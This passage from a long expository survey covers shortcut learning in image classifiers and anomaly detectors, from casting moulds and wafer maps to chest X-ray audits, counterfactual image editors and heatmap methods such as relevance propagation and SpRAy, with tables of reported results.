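In this example the defective part still scores higher than the good one, so a new threshold would solve the problem. A new threshold may also partly fix the real detector, because F1 scores and miss rates depend on the threshold and do not show whether the ranking got worse. But a factory would first have to notice that something had changed, and few people would expect a software update that improves the images to cause missed defects.

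Two further results support the fine-detail explanation. First, when the detector summed absolute instead of squared differences, which gives small, widespread differences more weight, the new resizing lowered the average F1 score further, from 0.93 to 0.74. With fourth powers, which give those differences less weight, the score fell only from 0.91 to 0.83. Second, when every image was blurred in training and afterwards to remove the high frequencies, D2Neighbors scored 0.94 with the original resizing and 0.93 with the new one. So it did not need the fine detail to find the defects in these five categories, though a blur might hide defects only a pixel or two wide.

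PatchCore has some protection against widespread noise. It uses a network trained on other images to describe each small patch of the product, compares the patches with a stored collection from good parts, and scores the image by its most unusual patch, so faint differences across the image don't accumulate in the score. Its average still fell from 0.92 to 0.85, mostly because of the toothbrush category. In the other four categories, the average fell from 0.93 to 0.91.

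PatchCore's drop is less clearly the result of a shortcut. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that smoothing weakened the thin, bent bristles that are the actual defect, which would mean the detector lost real evidence. But PatchCore scored 0.98 on smoothed toothbrush images when the blur was added before training, so the defects must still have been visible. The mismatch between sharp training images and smoothed new ones may have mattered more than the loss of detail.

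The experiment shows that both detectors' outputs depend on how software resizes the images. It doesn't show how often this causes problems in factories. The researchers simulated the change in resizing on benchmark images and chose the five categories because D2Neighbors had done well on them.

### Other anomaly detectors

Several members of the group had already tested three common types of detector for such effects in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020). The first, a kernel density estimator, uses a soft minimum of distances, much as D2Neighbors does. The second, an autoencoder, compresses and reconstructs an image, and uses the reconstruction error as the anomaly score. The third, a deep one-class model, measures how far an image's activations in a trained network lie from those of normal images.

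MVTec-AD includes outlines of the defects, so the researchers could compare them with heatmaps of each detector's score. They defined a "Clever Hans score" as the detector's AUC minus the similarity between heatmap and outline, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no overlap. A high score means that the detector detects defects accurately but its heatmaps highlight other areas. For each detector, the table lists one of the three products with the highest Clever Hans scores.

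| Detector | Product | AUC | Similarity | Clever Hans score | Actual defect | What the heatmap highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density estimator | Wood | 0.947 | 0.321 | 0.626 | Small holes | Stripes in the wood |
| Autoencoder | Bottle | 0.950 | 0.259 | 0.691 | Contamination in the centre | Fine details near the edge |
| Deep one-class model | Zipper | 0.924 | 0.175 | 0.749 | Opening in the zipper | Edge of the fabric |

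Every detector showed the effect in at least some cases. The researchers attribute this to the structure of the detectors and not, as in the medical cases, to accidental patterns in the data. They explain this most precisely for the kernel density estimator. When images have many values, the distances between different pairs of images become almost equal. The soft minimum then behaves like an average, and the score is roughly the squared distance to the mean of all the training images. No single piece of wood looks like the mean of many pieces, so its stripes count as a deviation even if they are normal, and adding more training images would not fix this.

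The evidence is broader than that of the resizing experiment but weaker, because a heatmap that marks only part of a defect or misrepresents the detector also produces a high Clever Hans score. The researchers did not, for example, remove the stripes from the wood to see whether the anomaly score fell. They found that averaging the three detectors' scores gave a lower AUC than the deep model alone, but also a lower Clever Hans score.

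Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020) found in *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* that deep one-class models, a type of anomaly detector, can rely on watermarks in images.

### Moulds, backgrounds and production speed

Some factories have enough defective parts to train an ordinary classifier, and the shortcuts these classifiers learn resemble those of medical classifiers. The casting case began with 139 images of good parts and 141 of defective ones, taken during a quality-control project with the company Deevio. Most of the defects were pinholes, small pores in the metal. The classifier got every test image right.

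Posada-Moreno and colleagues then examined the classifier's internal activations. Their method cuts the images of defective parts into squares, keeps the squares that a heatmap marks as important, and groups them by the activations they produce. For each group, it calculates a concept direction, the direction in activation space along which images with a certain feature differ from images without it. A group's importance is the share of defective images for which a small step in that direction raises the score for "defective".

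The groups showed pinholes, a yellow line along an edge, and letters from the back of the part. In each run, all but one group had an importance between 0.71 and 1. An expert on the process explained that the defective parts had come from a different mould, with a slightly different shape and different letters. The mould was a confounder in this dataset, so the perfect test score was weak evidence that the classifier could find pinholes in parts from any other mould.

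This is good evidence that the classifier's output was sensitive to the letters and the line, but it does not show how many answers depended on them. Measuring that would require erasing the letters, or photographing good parts from the second mould. An older method that stretches small pieces of the image to full size found the yellow line but no group of pinholes, which wrongly suggested that the classifier used only the line.

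Reports about backgrounds are less specific. *Cognitive Visual Inspection Service for LCD Manufacturing Industry* (2021) warns that a network classifying defects in display panels may focus on the background pattern, and proposes giving the network the matching background as an extra input so that it can separate the defect from it. This is a precaution against a shortcut that was suspected but not measured. Mezher and Marble found that models trained to draw a box around the defect as well as classify it had a higher AUC on new backgrounds than ordinary classifiers. Learning to draw boxes may steer training towards the defect and away from its surroundings, but the two kinds of model also differ in other ways.

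Shortcuts in manufacturing also occur outside image models. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* cites a case from sheet-metal production in which models that predicted product quality from sensor data prioritized production speed, which was irrelevant, over the forces applied to the metal.

### Wafer maps

In the casting case, it is unclear whether the second mould caused the pinholes or happened to produce the defective parts in the dataset. The same question arises on a larger scale in a study of semiconductors. Manufacturers make many chips at once on a round slice of silicon called a wafer, then test each chip and record the results on a map. Some patterns of failed chips, such as a ring around the edge or a line across the wafer, help engineers trace the fault. WM-811K is a widely used collection of 811,457 such maps, of which about 25,500 have one of eight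 defect labels.

Tolani (2026), in *Hidden Clues in WM-811K*, trained separate networks of the same design on four versions of each map and measured how well they predicted these labels. The first version showed only the layout (which positions on the wafer hold a chip), with every chip marked as working. The second had the original number of failed chips, placed at random. The third also matched the number of failures at each approximate distance from the centre, and the fourth was the original map. The main measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the eight labels. Guessing labels at random in proportion to their frequency would score 0.125.

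| What the map shows | Macro-F1 | Edge ring | Centre | Nearly all chips failed | Scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout only | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Layout and number of failures | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Also distance from the centre | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| Original map | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.70 |

A network shown no failed chips identified edge rings with an F1 score of 0.90, compared with 0.97 when it was given the full map. The layout was much less useful for identifying scratches, which depends on the exact arrangement of the failures. The results for wafers on which nearly all chips failed are less reliable because there were only 149 such wafers.

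The usual kind of leakage does not explain the result. The benchmark's own training and test sets had 92 identical maps in common, so Tolani made new sets that kept together wafers from the same production batch, as well as batches that shared an identical map. Tolani deliberately let the same layouts appear in both training and test sets to measure how much the layout predicts. The 0.38 therefore applies to layouts the network has seen before. The network would have learned no such associations for a new product with an unfamiliar layout, and any guess it made from that layout could be wrong.

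Whether the layout is a shortcut depends partly on where the correlation comes from. Tolani thinks the manufacturing process for certain layouts may be prone to certain defects. *Navigating Shortcuts* would call this correlation "world-induced", meaning that it also exists outside the dataset. A "sampling-induced" correlation instead arises from how people collected the data. For example, experts labelled only some of the wafers, and if they looked at one product mainly during a period of edge problems, its layout would predict edge rings in the dataset but not in the factory.

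A correlation that exists in the world, and not only in the dataset, can still be a shortcut, depending on the task, as with portable X-ray machines. The layout may be fair evidence of which fault is most likely on a product, but not of which pattern a particular map shows. A classifier that relied on it might label a scratch as an edge ring because the product usually has edge rings, and engineers would then look for the wrong fault.

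Tolani's experiment shows that this shortcut is available, but not that classifiers trained on full maps use it. The network that scored 0.38 was trained on the layout alone, whereas full maps also include the failures. To test this, a researcher could transfer a pattern of failures from one layout to another and check whether the output of a classifier trained on full maps changes.

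## Testing for shortcuts through inputs and outputs

A behavioural test uses only a classifier's inputs and outputs. Moving a pattern of failed chips from one wafer layout to another would be one example. Comparing groups of images can suggest a shortcut but cannot confirm it. Changing a single feature of an image can show that the classifier relies on that feature, provided the edit changes nothing else. Image-generating models can now make such edits to features as complex as a pacemaker, but they also make it harder to be sure that nothing else has changed.

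### Accuracy by subgroup

The simplest test sorts the images by label and by whether they contain the suspected artifact, and then computes the accuracy in each group. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of these values:

worst-group accuracy = minimum over all groups g of (correct answers in g ÷ images in g)

Suppose a pneumothorax classifier processes 1,000 X-rays, with these results:

| Group | Images | Correct answers | Accuracy |
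|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, drain | 80 | 76 | 95% |
| Pneumothorax, no drain | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| No pneumothorax, drain | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| No pneumothorax, no drain | 880 | 856 | 97% |

The overall accuracy is 95% and the worst-group accuracy is 30%. A classifier that relied on drains would produce this pattern, missing the disease in patients without a drain and raising false alarms in healthy patients with one. But these two groups are small because drains and the disease usually occur together. With 6 correct answers out of 20, the true accuracy for the worst group could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%.

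More images would narrow that range but would not identify the cause. In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) give the example of pacemakers and text markers that tend to appear in the same X-rays. Comparing scores cannot show which of the two the classifier uses.

A related test changes the mix of images instead of splitting them up. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) trained classifiers on data in which a confounder, such as the patient's sex, was correlated with the disease, then tested them on data with the correlation reversed. A classifier that relies heavily on the confounder can do worse than guessing on such data. Müller and Berens found that the classifiers' reliance on the confounder depended on how strong the correlation was in the training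 data.

Automated subgroup audits can also raise false alarms. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) tested a set of detection methods on artificial data that contained no shortcut. Three methods raised an alarm every time, including demographic parity, a common fairness measure that compares how often a classifier flags members of each group.

### Testing at outside sites

In external validation, researchers run the finished classifier on images from a hospital or factory that supplied none of the training data. They usually report the difference in AUC between the original site and the new one. A shortcut tied to the original site, such as a hospital's own tag, should stop working elsewhere. Unlike subgroup testing, this method needs no list of suspected artifacts.

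However, a gap can have causes other than a shortcut. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) compared chest X-ray classifiers on images from several hospitals. A network trained only on NIH images had an AUC for pneumonia of 0.74 on NIH images and 0.53 on images from a Boston hospital. A network of the same design whose training data included images from the Boston hospital did only slightly better there, scoring 0.73 on NIH images and 0.56 on Boston images. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from the Boston images or their labels rather than from a shortcut that failed to transfer. For example, the researchers counted every report that was uncertain about pneumonia as negative.

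The opposite error, missing a shortcut because it also works at the new hospital, is more dangerous. DeGrave and colleagues' results suggest that sex and view position could be such shortcuts. External validation is useful for measuring whether performance transfers, but it doesn't identify what the classifier relies on.

### Showing only the irrelevant part

An auditor can also cover the lungs in every X-ray and measure how well the rest of the picture predicts the diagnosis. If the rest contains no relevant information, the AUC should be about 0.5. An AUC of 0.75 would mean that something outside the lungs predicts the label.

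The meaning of that result depends on which network produced it. If the auditor trains a new network on the covered images, as Tolani did with wafer maps stripped of their failed chips, a high score shows only that a shortcut is available. A high score from the original classifier shows that it can respond to the surroundings, but it might not use them when the lungs are visible. A low score is also ambiguous, because a classifier that wasn't trained on X-rays with grey patches may respond to the patch itself.

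The mask can leak information too. If it follows the outline of the lungs, it reveals their size and shape, which disease can alter. A plain rectangle avoids this but hides more of the surroundings. Some legitimate evidence, such as a windpipe displaced by a collapsed lung, also lies outside the lungs, so a score above 0.5 does not always indicate a shortcut.

### Adding or removing the artifact

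A matched test compares two versions of the same image. If f(x) is the classifier's output for image x, the effect of the artifact on that image is

d = f(image with the artifact) − f(same image without it)

The patient, the disease and the scanner are the same in both versions of the image, so they cannot explain the difference in the classifier's output. The ink study used real ink to create the altered version, but most researchers edit the image digitally.

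The average of d over many images measures whether the artifact pushes scores in one direction. The average of its absolute value measures how much the scores move in either direction. Suppose adding a ruler raises the score by 0.2 for half the moles and lowers it by 0.2 for the other half. The signed average is zero and the absolute average is 0.2, so the classifier responds to the edit but does not treat the ruler as a sign of cancer. An auditor should report both figures, along with the number of answers that change.

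The main weakness of editing images is that a change in the classifier's output may be a response to the editing instead of the artifact. A pasted marker has edges, and an erased one leaves a patch that software filled in. A sham edit, such as DeGrave and colleagues' swaps of random patches, can check for this.

Matched tests are practical for ink, rulers and letters because these are easy to copy. Weng and colleagues note that a pacemaker in a chest X-ray is much harder to add or remove. Its wires cross the ribs and heart, and whatever lies behind them has to look natural after they are removed.

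### Generating the missing version

A counterfactual image shows how a picture would look if one thing about it were different. Many current methods produce these images with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. They add noise to an X-ray and then remove it in small steps, which lets the model fill in new content.

In FastDiME, Weng and colleagues' method, a separate classifier that recognises pacemakers guides these steps towards an image without one, while a penalty keeps the result close to the original. Halfway through, FastDiME also starts applying a mask that restores the original wherever the two versions barely differ. An older method, DiME, reran the whole noise-removal process at every step to work out what the finished image would look like. FastDiME uses a quick estimate instead, which cut the time for 1,000 face photographs from about 12 hours to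 46 minutes.

The auditor then gives both versions to the suspect diagnostic classifier. The test images don't need diagnoses, because the auditor only compares the two outputs with each other.

Weng and colleagues checked the method on classifiers with known degrees of bias. For each task they built three training sets, in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the diseased images contained the artifact. At 50% the artifact carried no information about the disease. The table gives each classifier's AUC on test images with the same mix as its training data and on a balanced mix. It then lists the changes in the classifier's score, which runs from 0 to 1.

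| Task and artifact | Share with artifact | AUC, same mix | AUC, balanced mix | Average absolute change | Artifact removed | Artifact added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.36 | −0.40 | +0.26 |
| | 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.15 | −0.14 | +0.03 |
| | 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.12 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Pneumothorax, chest drain | 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.13 | −0.04 | +0.22 |
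| | 75% | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.07 | −0.01 | +0.10 |
| | 50% | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Skin cancer, ruler | 100% | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.19 | −0.15 | +0.20 |
| | 75% | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.10 | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| | 50% | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.09 | +0.04 | +0.03 |

In all three tasks, the more biased the training set was, the more the edits changed the output. This is good evidence that the method detects strong shortcuts, but less convincing evidence that it detects moderate ones. Using pacemakers would not have helped the balanced pacemaker classifier, yet its scores changed by 0.12 on average, in directions that nearly cancelled out. Some of that change is probably noise from the editing, so the moderately biased classifier's average absolute change of 0.15 means little, and only the signed changes reveal its shortcut. For rulers, the absolute change was almost the same for the moderately biased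 classifier (0.10) as for the balanced one (0.09).

In the drain results, the most biased classifier's performance fell from 0.98 to 0.65 when the mix changed, so it must have relied heavily on drains or on something that came with them. Adding a drain raised its score by 0.22, but removing one lowered it by only 0.04, possibly because the edits left traces of the tube. A small change in the output could therefore mean that the classifier ignores the artifact or that the edit failed.

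Weng and colleagues also warn that the image generator may have learned the same correlation as the classifier. If most patients with pacemakers in its training data have enlarged hearts, the generator may shrink the heart when it removes the pacemaker. To reduce this risk, they trained the steering classifier for the medical images only on diseased patients, so that it could not use the disease to recognise the artifact. They also used the mask to keep the changes local.

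### Edits that change more than they should

Masking does not help when the suspected feature affects the whole image. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, built an editor called RadCF that converts a front-to-back X-ray into a back-to-front one. They trained ten classifiers for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) with increasingly strong planted correlations between effusion and view. Changing the view altered 11% of the answers when there was no planted correlation and 47% when the correlation was strongest. The problem was not visible in the AUC on real images, which stayed between 0.72 and 0.84.

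As with the pacemakers, the figure for the unbiased classifier is not zero. In a separate evaluation, RadCF changed the view in 99.6% of images, but the output of a reference classifier for effusion matched the patient's original status in only 72.6% of them. Some of the mismatches are errors by the reference classifier. In others, RadCF may have changed the fluid in the image, so a diagnostic classifier's output should change too.

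Researchers often use classifiers to judge whether an edit has worked, but the result depends on the classifier. When Xing and colleagues used RadCF to add or remove an effusion, its measured success rate on the same images ranged from 32% to 47% across six independent classifiers. The ranking of competing editors was nearly the same with all six, so comparisons between editors are more reliable than any single success rate.

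In *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*, Afaq and Raza (2026) measured unrequested changes directly. They gave several editors the same 2,400 requests to add or remove a disease. Three earlier editors made an unrequested change in 7% to 9% of cases, and the new editor did so in 0.8%. Two readers who did not know which editor had made each image reviewed a sample of 240 requests. They found unrequested changes in 7.1% of cases for the best earlier editor and 1.7% for the new one.

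Much of the new editor's advantage comes from its last step, which pastes the original pixels back outside a selected region. This guarantees that nothing outside the region changes, but not that the region was chosen correctly. *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (2026) also proposes restricting edits to a region, and its editor, InstructX2X, made unrequested changes in 8% of cases in Afaq and Raza's comparison.

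Edits have become easier to request. *Leveraging Vision-Language Foundation Models to Reveal Hidden Image-Attribute Relationships in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes removing pacemakers and tubes with a single prompt, "Chest X-ray of a subject without support devices." An auditor who uses such a prompt still has to check what else the edit removed.

There is some disagreement about how realistic the edited images need to be. According to *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026), clinical plausibility matters for modelling a disease but is not required for an audit, which is about the classifier's decision. This is correct if the audit only tests whether the output depends on a feature. But an implausible image may be unlike anything the classifier will process in a clinic, so an error on it is weak evidence of errors on real patients.

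### RoentMod

Cooke and colleagues used an image editor to look for a different kind of shortcut, in which a classifier treats one disease as a sign of another. Many chest X-ray classifiers score a dozen or more findings at once. Very ill patients often have several of these findings, so a network could learn to raise all its scores whenever a patient looks ill.

RoentMod combines two existing models without further training. RoentGen, which generates chest X-rays from text, provides the medical knowledge, and a general image-to-image model lets the software start from an existing picture. The user provides a real X-ray and a prompt such as "right pleural effusion". The software partly covers the X-ray with noise, then removes the noise, guided by the prompt. A strength setting between 0 and 1 determines how much of the original can change. The researchers chose 0.4 after a radiologist compared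 sample images.

To check the edits, the researchers added eight findings to each of 100 X-rays without disease. Two radiologists each read 400 of the resulting images without knowing the prompts. They judged 93% of the images realistic, though they saw no real X-rays for comparison. The requested finding was visible in 89% to 99% of images for six of the prompts: enlarged heart, edema (fluid in the lungs), pleural effusion, pneumonia, hernia and lung mass. The researchers dropped emphysema and lung nodules, which were visible in only 76% and 70% of images.

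They then tested four publicly available classifiers. Two were conventional networks from the TorchXRayVision library, one trained on NIH images and the other on several collections. The other two, ElixrB and Ark+, were foundation models. Each classifier scored a real X-ray without disease and six edited versions, each with one added finding. Because the classifiers use their scales differently, the researchers converted every score to a percentile among that classifier's scores for the whole collection.

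In all four classifiers, adding one finding changed the scores for the others. The effect was strongest in ElixrB, whose pneumonia and edema scores rose by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+ was the least affected overall, but an added lung mass still raised its scores for the other findings by 20 to 58 points. The network trained only on NIH images was less affected than the one trained on several collections, so more varied training data did not prevent the effect.

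These changes are large, but RoentMod may have caused some of them by adding findings that nobody requested. For most prompts, the radiologists saw an unrequested enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the images. For edema prompts the figure was 92%, which is less surprising because heart failure often causes edema. A classifier that raises its score for an enlarged heart after an edit may therefore be right. Unrequested edema was also common. Unrequested findings don't explain the higher hernia scores well, however, because hernias were not among the frequent additions.

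The researchers compared the edited images with untouched originals, so the classifiers may also have responded to traces of the editing. A better control would have been images edited by the same process with a prompt for a normal X-ray. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the edited images may contain changes that human readers cannot see. The experiment is good evidence that the classifiers respond to more than the finding they are scoring, but the percentile changes probably overstate the effect.

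Cooke and colleagues also trained a new classifier on 65,315 real NIH images and 136,000 synthetic ones. They could not assume that each edited image contained only the requested finding, so they used the radiologists' readings as labels. For example, if the radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 40% of the images made with a given prompt, the label for "enlarged heart" was 0.4. The table compares the new classifier's AUC with that of the library network trained only on real NIH images.

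| Finding | NIH | Boston | Alicante, Spain | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.93 → 0.96 | 0.76 → 0.81 | 0.89 → 0.91 | 0.74 → 0.81 |
| Edema | 0.77 → 0.96 | 0.69 → 0.77 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0.72 → 0.77 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.89 → 0.94 | 0.82 → 0.88 | 0.84 → 0.85 | 0.83 → 0.86 |
| Pneumonia | 0.74 → 0.80 | 0.53 → 0.55 | 0.67 → 0.69 | 0.54 → 0.57 |
| Hernia | 0.88 → 0.99 | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.80 → 0.91 | not tested |
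| Lung mass | 0.83 → 0.89 | 0.63 → 0.61 | 0.86 → 0.85 | 0.58 → 0.59 |

The improvement was generally smaller in Alicante and at Stanford than on the NIH images. RoentGen was trained on images from Boston, so Boston is not a true outside site. The two networks also differed in training procedure and number of training images, so fewer shortcuts may not be the only reason for the gains.

When the researchers repeated the editing test on the new classifier, most of the unwanted changes had disappeared. But they used the same editor for training and testing, so the classifier may only have learned how RoentMod's images look. Each edited training image had only one requested finding, and the classifier developed a new tendency to score a finding too low when another was present. This could lead to missed diagnoses in real patients, who often have several findings.

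### Varying what the network encodes

In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) changed the network instead of the image. They studied attributes such as age, which a classifier may have good reason to use because many diseases become more common with age. They therefore used a narrower definition than the two-condition one, counting an attribute as a shortcut only if using it made the classifier less fair without considerably improving its performance.

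They train many versions of a classifier that encode age to different degrees. Each version has two outputs, one for the disease and one for age, which share a set of layers. During training, a scaling factor controls how the age output affects the shared layers. A positive factor makes them encode more information about age, and a negative one makes them encode less. They train five classifiers for each of 25 factors, which gives 125 classifiers per experiment.

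A linear probe, a simple model trained to predict age from the activations of the last shared layer, measured how much age information remained. For an effusion classifier trained in the ordinary way, the probe's average error was 11.9 years. Always guessing the average age gave an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained specifically to predict age had an error of 6.4 years.

They measured unfairness by fitting two curves, one for how the share of correctly flagged patients changes with age and one for how the share of false alarms does. The unfairness score s is the average steepness of the two:

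s = ½ (|slope for correct flags| + |slope for false alarms|)

With a score of s, performance differs by a factor of roughly e^(s·Δa) over Δa years, so a score of 0.02 corresponds to about 22% per decade. If the versions that encode more information about age are consistently less fair, the test is positive for a shortcut.

To validate the test, the researchers removed images to create a biased training set, in which patients with effusion were on average 11.2 years older than those without, and a balanced set with no age difference. They measured the relationship between encoding and unfairness with a rank correlation, which is negative when more encoding goes with more unfairness. The correlation was −0.67 for the biased set, −0.22 for the original data, and not significantly different from zero for the balanced set. They also applied the test to race in a classifier for enlarged hearts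 and found a shortcut. Some versions of that classifier were fairer without being less accurate.

Comparing the datasets also showed that encoding age is not enough to establish that a classifier uses it as a shortcut. Among classifiers that encoded age about equally well, with errors between 8.5 and 9.5 years, performance differed by 1.6% per decade of age after balanced training and by 47% per decade after biased training.

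In a skin classifier, acne patients were 18.6 years younger on average than the others, the network encoded age strongly, and its performance varied with age by up to 53% per decade. The test found no significant evidence of a shortcut, and Brown and colleagues suggest other causes, such as the condition looking different in different groups. However, the correlation was −0.18 (p = 0.07), close to the −0.22 (p = 0.02) that counted as a shortcut in the original X-ray data, so the acne result is better described as inconclusive than as evidence that there was no shortcut.

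The Brown test combines internal inspection with output testing. It intervenes on what the network encodes and measures the result with a probe, but it detects a shortcut by how the outputs change. Because the test requires retraining, its result applies to a training method, not a particular finished product. The journal version, *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, explains that the test detects whether a shortcut is statistically present in the training setup, not how strong it is.

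### The case for behavioural testing and its limits

The main argument for behavioural testing is that patients are harmed by wrong outputs, not by what a network encodes. A matched test measures the outputs directly, in units a clinic can use, such as the number of extra false alarms. It also works on a commercial product whose maker keeps the network secret, as Winkler and colleagues showed when they added scale bars to images for Moleanalyzer-pro. Internal inspection needs a further argument to link its findings to the outputs.

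Most of these tests need extra labels, such as which images contain a drain. The Brown test needs each patient's age or race, which many archives lack. FastDiME can edit images that have no diagnosis labels, but the classifier that guides its edits must be trained on examples with and without the artifact.

An auditor can also test individual artifacts, such as a hospital's metal token, find that the classifier uses none of them, and still miss a shortcut spread across the whole image.

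The most serious objection is that someone has to suspect a feature before testing it. External validation can reveal a drop in performance without this, but it can't identify the cause. In *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023) looked for candidate features automatically. They trained a network to summarise each image in a few numbers, then checked which of these predicted the label. In a collection of lemon photographs for quality control, one number represented the zoom level, which predicted the label because bad lemons tended to appear in close-up. They believe nobody had noticed this before. The correlation is a property of the collection, so finding out whether a particular classifier uses zoom level would still take a matched test, such as showing it the same lemon at two distances.

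## What heatmaps show and what they leave out

A heatmap scores every pixel or region of an image by its contribution to the classifier's output. An auditor can look through it for anything that should not matter, whereas a matched test requires the auditor to already suspect a specific feature, such as a ruler or a zoom level. But a high score marks only a location. It doesn't identify which property of that location affected the output, and it is weak evidence that the classifier learned a shortcut there.

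### Gradients, relevance and removal

The simplest heatmap uses gradients. For each pixel p, the software computes how much the score f for a class would change if the pixel's value xₚ changed very slightly:

map(p) = ∂f / ∂xₚ

*Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020) explains that a gradient heatmap replaces the network with a linear formula that holds only close to the image in question. The maps are usually noisy, and they miss features whose effect has levelled off. Suppose a classifier's melanoma score equals the amount of ink in the picture, up to a maximum of 1, and a picture has an ink value of 3. Changing the ink slightly leaves the score at 1, so the gradient is 0 even though the score comes entirely from the ink.

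Integrated gradients fixes this by averaging the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplying by the difference between the two images. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 after that, so the ink's attribution is 3 × ⅓ = 1, the whole score. Another variant, Grad-CAM, uses the activations of a late layer, which form coarse grids over the image. It weights each grid by its average gradient, adds the grids up and keeps the positive values.

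Samek and Müller object that a plain gradient explains how the score would change, not the score itself. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides up the score instead. It starts at the output and works back through the layers. Each neuron j has a relevance Rⱼ, which it passes down to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions z:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

The contribution zᵢⱼ is typically neuron i's activation times the weight of its connection to neuron j. If a neuron has a relevance of 0.9 and two neurons contributed 2 and 1 to its activation, they receive 0.6 and 0.3. No relevance appears or disappears on the way down, so the pixel scores add up to the output:

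Σₚ Rₚ = f(x)

In layer-wise relevance propagation, the relevance assigned to the pixels adds up to the classifier's score. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) calls this property conservation. It allows an auditor to add up the relevance in one corner of an image and find, for example, that it accounts for 40% of the score. However, conservation doesn't guarantee that the score is divided correctly among the pixels. The method's "flat" rule splits each neuron's relevance equally among its inputs, regardless of what they contributed, and still conserves the total.

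The third approach is to remove part of the image and measure the change in the score. Occlusion does this by covering one square at a time, usually with a plain colour. This is a behavioural test, whereas gradients and relevance propagation use the network's internals. The network may respond to the patch itself, and Li and colleagues warn that deleting even unimportant pixels can change the output enormously.

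Some anomaly detectors need no separate explanation method. Liznerski and colleagues designed one that outputs a coarse heatmap and sums the map's values to get the anomaly score. Each cell's value is therefore exactly the amount it adds to the score, but a person still has to work out what in that part of the image raised the score.

### The horse tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues examined two image classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers long used to compare such classifiers. One was a neural network first trained on another large photo collection. The other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small image patches statistically. Both did very well on the test set. But on some horse pictures, relevance propagation highlighted the horse and rider for the neural network and the lower left corner for the Fisher vector classifier.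 The corner contained a small tag naming the photograph's source, and about a fifth of the horse images had one.

The researchers then edited the images. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" score but left the neural network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". The researchers got the idea of testing the tag from the heatmap, and the edits established that the Fisher vector classifier relied on it.

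### Grouping the maps

A person can read only a small sample of heatmaps. If a fifth of the images have a tag, ten random heatmaps have about an 89% chance of including a tagged image. For an artifact in 2% of the images, the chance is only about 18%.

Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, to group heatmaps automatically. SpRAy computes a heatmap for every image in a class, shrinks the maps to the same small size, and applies spectral clustering, which groups maps that resemble each other more than they resemble the rest. The clustering also produces numbers called eigenvalues, and a large jump between consecutive eigenvalues suggests that the groups are well separated. A person can then inspect a few groups instead of thousands of maps.

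SpRAy found four groups of heatmaps for the Fisher vector classifier's horse images. One highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. The other two highlighted the tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. The tag probably formed two groups because its position in the shrunken map differs between the two formats. SpRAy sorted the maps by where the relevance was, so a person had to recognise that both groups showed the same object.

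SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the neural network. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had added padding along the borders of the others. In aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network used it to recognise aeroplanes. Changing the padding strongly affected its output. The researchers had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and missed this. Relevance along the border is easier to dismiss as noise in a single picture than when it recurs across a group of aeroplane heatmaps.

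*Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a 2026 review, still includes SpRAy among the methods for finding shortcuts. SpRAy probably works best for artifacts that appear in the same place across images, because heatmaps of a watermark whose position varies have less in common.

### Maps of networks without the shortcut

People often take the horse case as proof that heatmaps reveal what a classifier has learned. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tests whether heatmaps also highlight a watermark that a network has not learned to use. The researchers trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same 9,600 photographs, with a translucent watermark on some of the images or on none. The table gives the average AUC on test images with each watermark arrangement.

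| Watermark in training images | Test: 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Test: 50% of each | Test: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 50% of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

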